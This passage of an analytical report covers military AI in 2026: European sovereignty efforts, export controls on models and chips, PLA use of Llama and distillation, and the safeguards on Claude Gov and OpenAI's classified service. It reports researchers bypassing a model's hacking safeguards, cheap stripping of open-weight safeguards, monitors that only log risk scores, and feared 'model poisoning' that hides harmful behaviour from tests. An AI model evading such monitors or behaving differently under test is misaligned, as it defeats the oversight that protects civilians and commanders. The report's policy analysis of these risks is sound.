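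The French procurement agency, the DGA, has begun reviewing its contract clauses to require open architectures that can take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, as La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reported in November. Like the Pentagon's preference for modular systems, this requirement should make models easier to replace.

France has had less success at European level. It wanted the EU to recognise Arcadia as a European Defence Project of Common Interest, a status that can bring money from the European Defence Industry Programme. The EU has earmarked €325 million for such projects, according to Politis' *EU Proposes Five Joint Defence Projects to Boost Europe's Industrial Capabilities*. On 3 July the Commission chose five of nine proposals and left Arcadia out. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing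 Decision* (2026), the four rejected projects had unclear objectives and lacked maturity, including in their plans to bring together a range of companies and solutions.

In October, La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported that Paris had failed to secure European funding because the project was, for the time being, "too typically French". This explanation is consistent with the Commission's point about the range of companies but omits its complaint about unclear objectives. According to the July document, the four projects could receive money for further development and might succeed in a later call.

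### Germany: keeping company staff away from the data

On 28 April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German armed forces' cyber service, ruled out Palantir for a planned military cloud and AI project. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* (2026) reports that he objected to giving company staff access to national data. Euronews (2026) reports that he was interested in what the software could do.

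The German military planned to test software from three European companies over the summer and choose one by the end of the year, according to the industry blog Xpert.Digital. The candidates include Almato, a Stuttgart company, and, according to Euronews, the French company ChapsVision. Some German units already use Altra, a system from the Munich company Helsing, which has worked with Mistral on defence AI since 2025.

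Germany still buys some American technology for its armed forces. In 2025 the forces' own IT company, BWI, ordered an air-gapped cloud from Google, to run in German data centres. An air-gapped system can meet Daum's objection about who can see the data, provided the supplier's staff have no access to it. German forces would still depend on Google for new versions of the software.

Germany's clearest public commitment on military AI is in the 2021 coalition agreement, which rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely outside human control. This commitment does not cover a model that drafts intelligence summaries, even if officers use those summaries to choose targets.

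### Britain: American platforms and written rules

Britain left the EU in 2020, so the AI Act does not bind its government. The Ministry of Defence buys heavily from American companies. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with Palantir, which promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain. A few months later it awarded Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without competition. It also signed a £400 million deal with Google Cloud for a secure, isolated cloud. These announcements describe platforms but give few details of the language models that run on them, so it is difficult to tell which developer's safety training British forces rely on.

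The UK Ministry of Defence has published more than most defence ministries about how it wants staff to use AI. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, set out five principles, including reliability, clear human responsibility and the reduction of bias and harm. It also opposed weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", so the involvement required depends largely on the circumstances. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, turned the principles into instructions. It requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI and project teams to assess ethical risks. It applies to AI the ministry buys as well as AI it builds.

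JSP 936 is internal policy, so ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament, and a civilian harmed by a military model could not easily enforce it in court. MPs and journalists can still ask whether the ministry followed its published instructions.

### NATO: buying Maven first

NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025 for its own command centres. The procurement took about six months, among the fastest in the alliance's history. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for modernising its forces, defended the purchase in The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*. He argued that NATO needed a system quickly, that Maven was a finished product the United States already used, and that there was "no real competitor" that could deliver similar capabilities in time.

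French officers have questioned how well Maven works with other countries' systems. NATO has shared standards for this, known as Federated Mission Networking. Justel said in June 2026 that Maven did not have them built in, whereas France had designed Arcadia to follow them. Palantir told Ruitenberg that Maven complied with the principles behind the standards and that it was working towards certification. More than ten NATO systems already exchanged data with Maven. Justel was promoting a rival product, but his concern was reasonable because Maven still lacked full certification even though NATO had been training staff on it since August 2025.

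NATO members also adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021. Under these, AI applications should be lawful, reliable and traceable, people should remain responsible for them, users should be able to switch them off if they misbehave, and developers should reduce unwanted bias. For Maven, traceability might mean that an officer can trace a suggested target back to the drone image or intercepted message behind it. Modulos points out that the principles bind suppliers only through procurement and programme terms. NATO has not published its full contract with Palantir, so outsiders cannot see whether it requires this traceability.

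### Conditions on European Defence Fund money

The European Defence Fund, which is separate from the programme that did not select Arcadia, pays for joint research and development. By the end of 2025 it had supported 224 projects with about €4 billion, according to the European Commission's *Commission continues to strengthen European collaborative defence research and development* (2025). The law firm CMS counts another 57 projects, with €1.07 billion in funding, in April 2026. One of them, AIDA, is developing autonomous AI agents for cyber defence.

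Applicants to the European Defence Fund must assess the ethical issues in their proposals, and the Commission then screens the proposals with help from independent experts. The Fund cannot pay for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over selecting and attacking human targets, though it can pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures against such weapons.

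This is one of the few binding EU rules on military AI, but it is narrow. It does not cover AIDA, which is not a lethal weapon, or the same company's work when a national ministry alone funds it. It also applies mainly while the project lasts. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, found that no EU institution has the authority to track the Fund's AI systems after projects end. A Commission spokesperson told her that the Fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that".

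### What "sovereign" AI secures and what it costs

European officials use "sovereign" to mean several kinds of control. Daum wanted to keep company staff away from German data. Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) reported that the French chief of defence staff also treated control of data as central to sovereignty, and argued that France could rely on neither China nor the United States for it. Other governments worry that an American supplier or the US government might cut off the service. Ynetnews' *France moves to cut Palantir ties in tech sovereignty push* links the recent concern to US decisions to restrict foreign access to some advanced models.

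The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic gives Europeans another reason for concern. A European army using an integrator's product built on Claude might also have had to switch models, or at least wonder whether updates would continue, because of a dispute that did not involve Europe.

A state that runs an installed copy or an open-weight model on a national network solves much of the data problem, whatever the developer's nationality, but it has no guarantee of getting a better version later. That depends on a friendly developer keeping up with the frontier, and even Mistral trains its models on chips from the American company Nvidia. According to InternetUA's *Франція та Німеччина хочуть створити європейську альтернативу Palantir* (2026), Vandier considers control over data a more realistic short-term aim for Europe than full technological independence.

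The most visible drawback is delay. NATO had Maven in six months, while Arcadia will not enter service until at least the end of 2027. If a war started before then, French commanders would have to use older tools or an unfinished system. Ynetnews also cites experts who warn that giving up American platforms too quickly could weaken Europe's military and cybersecurity performance.

Each country may also end up paying for its own version. In July 2026 President Macron and Chancellor Merz issued a declaration on a "European sovereign digital backbone", with Arcadia as an example. *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the declaration as a promise to develop such a backbone, but InternetUA quotes a weaker commitment to consider doing so.

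By September, German officials had warned in government notes obtained by Politico that Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts" to build a German platform. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* that officials feared replacing dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. They accept in the notes that any German platform will have to exchange information with Arcadia, so agreed interfaces may matter more than a single European product.

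Other governments have taken a more gradual approach. The Dutch defence minister has promised to replace Palantir with European suppliers where possible, according to The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026). Under this approach, a ministry can keep a working tool until a replacement exists, but it could also delay the change indefinitely by saying that replacement is not yet possible.

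National control makes it easier for the army to investigate a model's errors and retrain it, provided the army has people who know how. None of these forms of control makes a model safer, however. A French model on a French network can omit "possibly" from a patrol report as easily as an American one can.

### Should the AI Act cover armies?

The legal argument for the exclusion is that EU states never gave the Union power over their national security. Recital 24 cites that point and the special character of defence policy, which is subject to international law. When EU governments were negotiating the Act, the Slovenian presidency called international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the context of lethal force, as quoted by the civil society group ECNL (2022). The laws of war address questions that a product safety law cannot, such as how much harm to civilians an attack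 may cause.

The EU treaties may not require an exclusion as broad as the one in the AI Act. The Court of Justice has held that a state cannot escape EU law simply by citing national security, as the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal commentary, argues that the exclusion contradicts the court's earlier case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. This criticism applies better to intelligence and police work, where national and public security overlap, than to an army's command system.

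There are also practical reasons for the exclusion. Civilian regulators can demand technical documents, and an enemy who obtained the file on a targeting system could learn how to deceive it. Formal checks take time, and an army at war may need to update a model within days. These are good reasons to keep classified files from ordinary market regulators, but weaker reasons to keep the standards themselves secret. Britain has published its directive without disclosing how any particular system works.

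Besliu's interviewees disagree about whether armies already have enough rules. Emanuele Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, says that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. Aljosa Ajanovic, of the digital rights group EDRi, is more concerned about military systems that later enter civilian life. He argues that by then regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data or what assumptions they built in. For example, a police force that adopts an army's surveillance model might have to certify it without knowing what its training data contained.

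Gambula may well be right that the rules exist, but outsiders can't confirm that the rules address the particular faults of language models. Ajanovic's point about timing is strong for models an army trained on secret data but weaker for an adapted Mistral model, because the developer already had to document the civilian original.

Military aviation regulation is a possible model for a compromise. EU civil aviation safety law generally does not cover military aircraft, but European states have their own military airworthiness authorities, and many use common requirements they developed through the European Defence Agency. A similar arrangement for AI could give security-cleared inspectors access to models and test results without involving civilian regulators. Gambula points to existing European defence standards that states could adopt as a shared baseline. Adoption would be voluntary, so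 the arrangement would have the least effect in countries that most wanted to avoid inspection.

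## Can export controls and licences keep a model out of a foreign military?

A government can forbid a developer to send a closed model's weights to a foreign army, and it can make the chips for training new models harder to get. But it can't take back weights that a developer has already published. The developer's licence may ban military use of them, but an army can ignore the ban and run the model anyway.

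### How an export control works

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles most dual-use items. It keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code and a technical description, and separate lists of restricted buyers, such as the Entity List, which includes Zhipu. Some end uses also require a licence even if neither the item nor the buyer is listed. For example, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its product will be used in Chinese military intelligence work.

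Export licensing suits chips fairly well. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming a refusal. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must confirm that the chips won't go to military users, explain how the buyer will keep such users from reaching them remotely, and list intended remote customers in certain countries. Washington would struggle to check all this, but the chips at least have a physical location.

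Export controls fit models less well, and the reason depends on what the government tries to control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers weights the easiest case, because they are technology that someone can send abroad. Yet the weights of a hosted model never leave the supplier's servers, so a control on them doesn't affect foreign users who send it prompts. It does affect the supplier's foreign engineers, because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

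Remote access is harder to control. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote use of controlled technology. A model's outputs are even harder to control. An answer might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks, but no official can review each answer before the model writes it. A routine intelligence summary would probably not count.

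### Rules on weights, access and chips

| Rule | What it controls | Published weights | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weights rule, January 2025 | Weights of the most advanced closed models | Exempt | Never enforced, now repealed |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Any foreign access to two models | Not relevant | Lifted after 18 days |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | Chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Not covered | In force |
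| EU Regulation 2021/821 | Listed dual-use items and some military end uses | Probably exempt | In force |
| China's draft list, October 2026 | Transfer of 23 AI technologies | Exempt if already public | Draft, with interim registration |

In its last week, the Biden administration created the first export control on model weights, which BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) presented as part of a plan for spreading AI safely. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that it left out those whose weights anyone could download. The threshold would also rise over time because, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, a closed model was exempt if its training took less computing than the training of the most advanced model with downloadable weights.

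This made sense, because requiring a licence for a closed model achieves little if a foreign army can download an equally strong one. But it also meant that any developer, including a Chinese one, could have loosened the American control by publishing a large enough model.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) points out that this announcement did not repeal the rule. The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), removed the list entry for weights. Nobody therefore knows how well the control would have worked.

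### Switching off a hosted model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a much broader control by sending Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which puts a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign staff in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its strongest models at the time. The department acted after a report that researchers had got past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

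Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter's two legal grounds were the government's power to control emerging technologies and a rule about products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that there was a factual basis for worrying about those services but finds no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner.

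Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

The episode shows that a government can cut foreign armies off from a hosted model within hours, but the order also cut off allies and ordinary businesses. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while users could get similar capabilities elsewhere. That may be right, but Anthropic also agreed to additional safeguards before the controls ended, so officials may simply have got what they wanted.

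### Controlling the chips instead

The November 2026 rule applies earlier, before a model exists. Chinese companies that can't import the best American chips can rent them in data centres abroad. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

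According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips together reach that threshold. Data centres that already supply more than this have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but generally exempts American companies there.

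BIS justifies the rule partly on the grounds that advanced models could help with weapons development and cyber-espionage, but the rule applies whether or not the Chinese customer has military ties. This is sensible, because the PLA can download models that civilian developers publish. The January policy on the H200 leaves a gap because an exporter can keep the chips from the PLA but can't stop it from downloading a published model that someone else trained on them.

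The November rule doesn't affect existing models, which an army can adapt with few chips. The sixteen H100s that the PLA buyer wanted in May 2025 were about 2 per cent of the threshold. Other American rules on military users might still forbid renting that many, but a data centre would have to know who the customer was. The November rule is more likely to slow the next generation of Chinese models than to stop the PLA from adapting the current one.

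BIS can also punish a company for the models it trains. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that in May 2025 the agency warned that foreign companies might go on the Entity List for training models that could support Chinese military intelligence, even if they had broken no export rule. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American technology, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading the company's models. Zhipu has continued to publish its models.

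### The European regulation

Under EU Regulation 2021/821, someone in the EU who makes controlled software available online to people outside the EU is exporting it. Mistral therefore couldn't avoid the regulation just by offering a model for download instead of shipping it on a disk. However, the EU's control list has no entry for foundation models and exempts publicly available software.

Under Article 4, exporters may also need a licence for an unlisted item with a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. But the definition of military end use is based on hardware. It covers building the item into listed military equipment, or using it to make or maintain such equipment. A model inside a missile's guidance system might qualify, but one that drafts intelligence summaries on an office server probably would not, although armies today are much more likely to want the latter.

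### China's draft list

China has gone further than the EU in naming AI models and agents as controlled technology. A draft it published on 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence. Other items would need a licence.

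The draft and the June letter to Anthropic treat remote access in opposite ways. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A foreign army could therefore use the model on a Chinese server, although few armies would send secret information there.

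The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Public consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final rules are issued, companies must register certain transfers. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly.

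The Chinese government seems to want advance notice of open releases, and perhaps the power to block one, more than it wants to end them. That could change. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (which also trades as Z.AI) about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

### Llama and the limits of a licence

A developer can publish a model's weights and still attach conditions to their use. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, for example, bans military, warfare and espionage applications. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper that six Chinese researchers had published that June. Some of them worked at two institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They had further trained Llama 2 13B, an early and fairly small version, on military material to make ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering questions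 relevant to operational decisions.

Meta said that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also played down the importance of a single outdated model. The researchers had used about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount for a language model. They reported that ChatBIT beat some rival models but didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether ChatBIT had entered service. The paper is good evidence that Meta's ban failed to keep Llama out of a military laboratory, but it gives little reason to think the PLA gained much from the model.

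A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would allow US defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, to use Llama. It later extended permission to several allies and to NATO. A licence mostly restrains organisations that care about breaking it, so Meta's earlier ban on military use had probably been more effective against Lockheed Martin, which Meta could realistically sue, than against the Academy of Military Science.

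Other developers, including DeepSeek, no longer try to exclude armies.

| Model | Licence | Position on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta's own | Ban, with permission for the US and selected allies |
| DeepSeek V3 (original release) | DeepSeek's own | Ban |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.2 | MIT | No restriction |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |

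The MIT licence requires users to do little more than keep the copyright notice, and Apache 2.0 adds terms on patents. The usual definition of open source excludes any licence that restricts use in a particular field, so a developer that bans military use can't call its model open source under that definition.

A company can release different models under different licence terms. Mistral, for example, offered some earlier models only for research. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Developers are therefore adding conditions again, but to earn money rather than to prevent military use.

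### Training on another company's answers

Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, avoids both kinds of control. The new model's developer never holds the original model's weights, so it needs neither an export licence nor an open-weight licence for them. The usual barriers are the supplier's terms of service and its checks on who is using the original model.

The Reuters review of military distillation, carried by AsiaOne, drew on an analysis by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, which covered more than 60 Chinese papers. Reuters verified the academic literature and found about two dozen more cases with military links. In the clearest of these, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted help with sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They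 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that monitors social media. Anthropic says it doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to firms that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations, but this didn't stop the researchers from using the model.

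Two of the more directly military cases in the review are weaker evidence that American models were used. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could navigate and help choose targets without a radio link. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model in simulated naval operations. Reuters does not name an American model as the teacher model in either case. The "more than 80 papers and patents" are therefore not evidence of more than 80 military systems built from ChatGPT or Claude.

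A search for papers on distillation also can't show how common the practice is across the PLA, because it looks only for papers that describe it and misses secret projects, which don't appear in journals. The American models in the two clearest cases are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and by 2026 a PLA unit could get better code summaries from a Chinese model it had downloaded. Cheung argues that the researchers doing the distilling want something more valuable, the reasoning steps that lead a strong model to its answer. That would be a greater loss for American developers, but neither case clearly involves it.

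China's foreign ministry and the PLA did not respond to Reuters' questions about the papers. Beijing has rejected the wider American accusations as AI "hegemonism" and says that US companies use similar methods. Moonshot denied in July that it had built its Kimi K3 model through distillation. As the Chinese government suggests, distillation is ordinary practice in the industry, and the dispute is about doing it without permission. But that doesn't rebut the evidence from Unit 96941, whose researchers named the American model they used.

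### Should anyone publish strong weights?

The June order gave American allies a practical reason to want the independence that open weights offer. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) warns companies outside the United States that abrupt policy changes may cut off their access to American AI tools, and an allied army that relied on a hosted model would face the same risk. An army with its own copy of an open-weight model would have been unaffected on 12 June.

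This independence also means that nobody can refuse a user. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee says that anyone can remove the safeguards on Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The PLA, the armies of China's rivals and any competent criminal can all do this.

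Much of the disagreement depends on how far ahead of Chinese models the published model would be. If an American company published weights no better than Zhipu's, allies would gain an alternative to Chinese models and the PLA would gain very little. If it published its strongest model, it would give away whatever lead remained. The committee found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want, which suggests that American companies could publish stronger models than they do now before those models helped China much. That might not hold for a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, in which a small lead matters during a conflict.

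The two House committees also propose barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, while building up American open-weight models. The ban on contract work is easier to enforce than an export control because the government can refuse to pay a contractor that breaks it. But a contractor can reliably comply only if it knows which models it is using. The committees acknowledge that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in another product without disclosing where it came from.

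A ban would also force some contractors to pay more or accept weaker tools until American alternatives improved, because they choose Chinese models for being cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The committees compare this with the $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in American networks, which they think would have cost far less if the US government had acted sooner. When a model runs on a closed network, the danger is that its developer trained it to behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, rather than that it will send data to Beijing. Banning Chinese models would reduce that risk, but contractors would still have to test whatever they used instead.

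## Which safeguards still work on a military network?

Even a model from a trusted American developer loses some of its safeguards when a military installs it on a closed network. Its safety training comes with the weights, but the developer can no longer see what users ask or step in when they misuse the model. If the developer hosts the model instead, it can keep its own filters running, but the military then depends on that developer every day.

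| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Yes | Some remains | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Runtime safeguards | Detect harmful use and sometimes block it | Record risk scores but cannot block anything | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| Contract limits | Full usage policy | Fewer limits, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically | All lawful purposes, with restrictions that OpenAI says it can check |

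### What Claude Gov keeps and loses

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The fullest public account of its safeguards is in the August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out facts that neither side disputed.

Safety training carries over best to a military network because the military doesn't have to turn it on. Claude Gov probably refuses less than commercial Claude, since the court attributed the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the agency's use of the commercial model. The court didn't say how much less, or on which subjects. Safety training can also fail. The court noted that a model's answers can diverge from its developer's goals, and that the risk grows when the model works as an agent with little or no human supervision.

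On commercial Claude, runtime safeguards can stop some harmful responses that training fails to prevent, but Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores. If an officer with a grudge asked Claude Gov to assemble a file on a neighbour and the model complied, the monitor might give the prompt a high score, but the officer would still get the file and Anthropic would never see the score. Someone at the Pentagon or a contractor could review the scores afterwards, but the ruling doesn't establish whether anyone does.

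As for the usage policy, Anthropic would normally have learnt of a breach only from the customer, a contractor or the press.

The war with Iran showed that a developer may not know how a military uses its models. According to The Intercept, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombing campaign, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. His answer isn't evidence that Claude was involved, but if a model does contribute to a disaster and its developer can't find out, the developer can't correct the fault.

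An installed copy also takes longer to fix. If Anthropic discovered that a certain kind of prompt bypassed Claude's training, it could adjust the filters on its commercial service while it worked on a better model. On a closed network, it would have to train a replacement, deliver it, and wait for the Pentagon and its cloud providers to test and approve it.

These facts come mainly from declarations by two Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the case. But the Pentagon did not contradict the executives, though it had the models on its own networks and a strong incentive to do so. Government lawyers relied on one executive's description of the testing for part of their argument.

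### What the Pentagon feared

In his memo of 2 March, Michael warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He mentioned both deliberate interference during an operation and "drift", in which Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A new version can be worse than the old one, but an installed copy cannot drift in this way because prompts do not change its weights.

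The government's account of the danger soon changed. On 17 March, Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. In April, Anthropic assured the D.C. Circuit that it had no "kill switch", as Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. Government lawyers eventually wrote in the California case that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and that they were worried about "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in a future version.

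This second fear is more technically plausible. A developer could in principle train a model to behave well in ordinary tests and badly under some rare condition, and nobody can rule this out by reading the weights. But the District Court found nothing to suggest that Anthropic had done so or planned to. The Pentagon said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government did not claim that the audit had found any. It also offered no evidence that the tests on each new version would miss a planted fault. It is still unclear how much those tests would catch, but the government had the burden of explaining why they weren't enough, and it didn't try to.

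The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Katsas suggested putting the kill switch aside and said the Pentagon was still concerned that the model "is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

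An unpredictable model can mislead a commander without anyone intending it to, and changing suppliers doesn't remove that risk because the replacement will be opaque too. Distrust of the supplier is a better reason to change, but it concerns what the company might put into its next model, not what it can do to the one already installed. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because the company trains each new version.

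### What OpenAI says it can check

In its post of 28 February 2026, OpenAI criticised other developers for reducing their safety guardrails in national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. The facts about Claude Gov partly support this criticism.

OpenAI, by contrast, says it won't give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or ones without safety training. It says it runs and updates the safety classifiers itself, and that cleared safety researchers are "in the loop" alongside the engineers who help the government use the system. OpenAI says these measures let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines.

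Verification would require a person as well as a classifier. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a man's phone records. The request looks much the same whether the man is a foreign suspect or an American whom the military has no authority to watch. A classifier could flag it, but a person would then have to find out who the man is and why the user wants the summary. OpenAI doesn't explain whether its staff can see individual prompts, whether a flag blocks the model's answer, or whether officials must respond to questions about the flag.

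OpenAI's engineers could work close enough to operations to notice misuse that no classifier would catch. The Intercept obtained a contract amendment dated 27 February that allows them to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. But the amendment describes their job as helping government employees install and use the system, and they may find it awkward to report the people they are there to help. Engineers with security clearances also can't freely tell uncleared colleagues about classified work, so OpenAI's leaders might not hear the details.

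OpenAI also says its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on the device, and it supplies its models only through the cloud. This argument is good when applied to a drone that must keep working after losing its radio link, but weaker for a weapon that stays connected, or for a headquarters system that chooses targets and sends them to weapons elsewhere. In those cases, OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the contract.

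The arrangement doesn't cover the whole Pentagon either. In an update on 2 March, OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This keeps OpenAI's model out of the agencies most likely to handle large amounts of intercepted communications, but a later agreement with them might not include the same safeguards.

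Outsiders can check very little of this. OpenAI published extracts from the contract, but The Intercept (2026) reported in March that neither the company nor the government was releasing the full contract. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the amendment that emerged in September. The heading suggests that the two sides agreed on some form of oversight, but it doesn't show who oversees whom or what happens after a violation.

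The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI. This is only weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks.

If OpenAI's service works as its post describes, it has much stronger runtime protection than Claude Gov. The overall comparison is harder to judge because Anthropic's contract limits, as written, were stricter.

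### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the Pentagon sought a custom model with "minimal refusal rates" in one version of its contract with OpenAI, labelled P00003. That version was among the records The Intercept had sued to obtain.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft.

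There are reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received is labelled a draft. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of a version P00003. When Biddle asked, the government's lawyer confirmed that the version with the phrase was final. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. One of Michael's assistants then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released records and the real contract.

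Still, OpenAI could be right. Two texts can carry the same version number if negotiators change the wording before signing, and an official collecting hundreds of pages could easily have released the wrong one. The lawyer's first answer may have been a careless assumption. The Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the signed clause. Both sides agree that the Pentagon asked for the wording in the released document, so it is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted in early 2026.

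A clause that sets only a low refusal rate doesn't specify which requests the model should still refuse. Military work includes many requests that a civilian model might wrongly refuse, such as translating a captured bomb-making manual or estimating the damage from an air strike. A developer could meet the clause by teaching the model to recognise legitimate work, or by teaching it to refuse almost nothing, including a request to track an American journalist. A safer clause would list the kinds of request the model should accept and those it should still refuse, and testers would measure the two separately.

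A lower refusal rate would matter more on an installed copy than on OpenAI's hosted service, where classifiers might stop a harmful request that the model accepted. Claude Gov's monitor couldn't stop such a request, so with Claude Gov the model's own refusal is the last technical barrier.

### Oversight or independence

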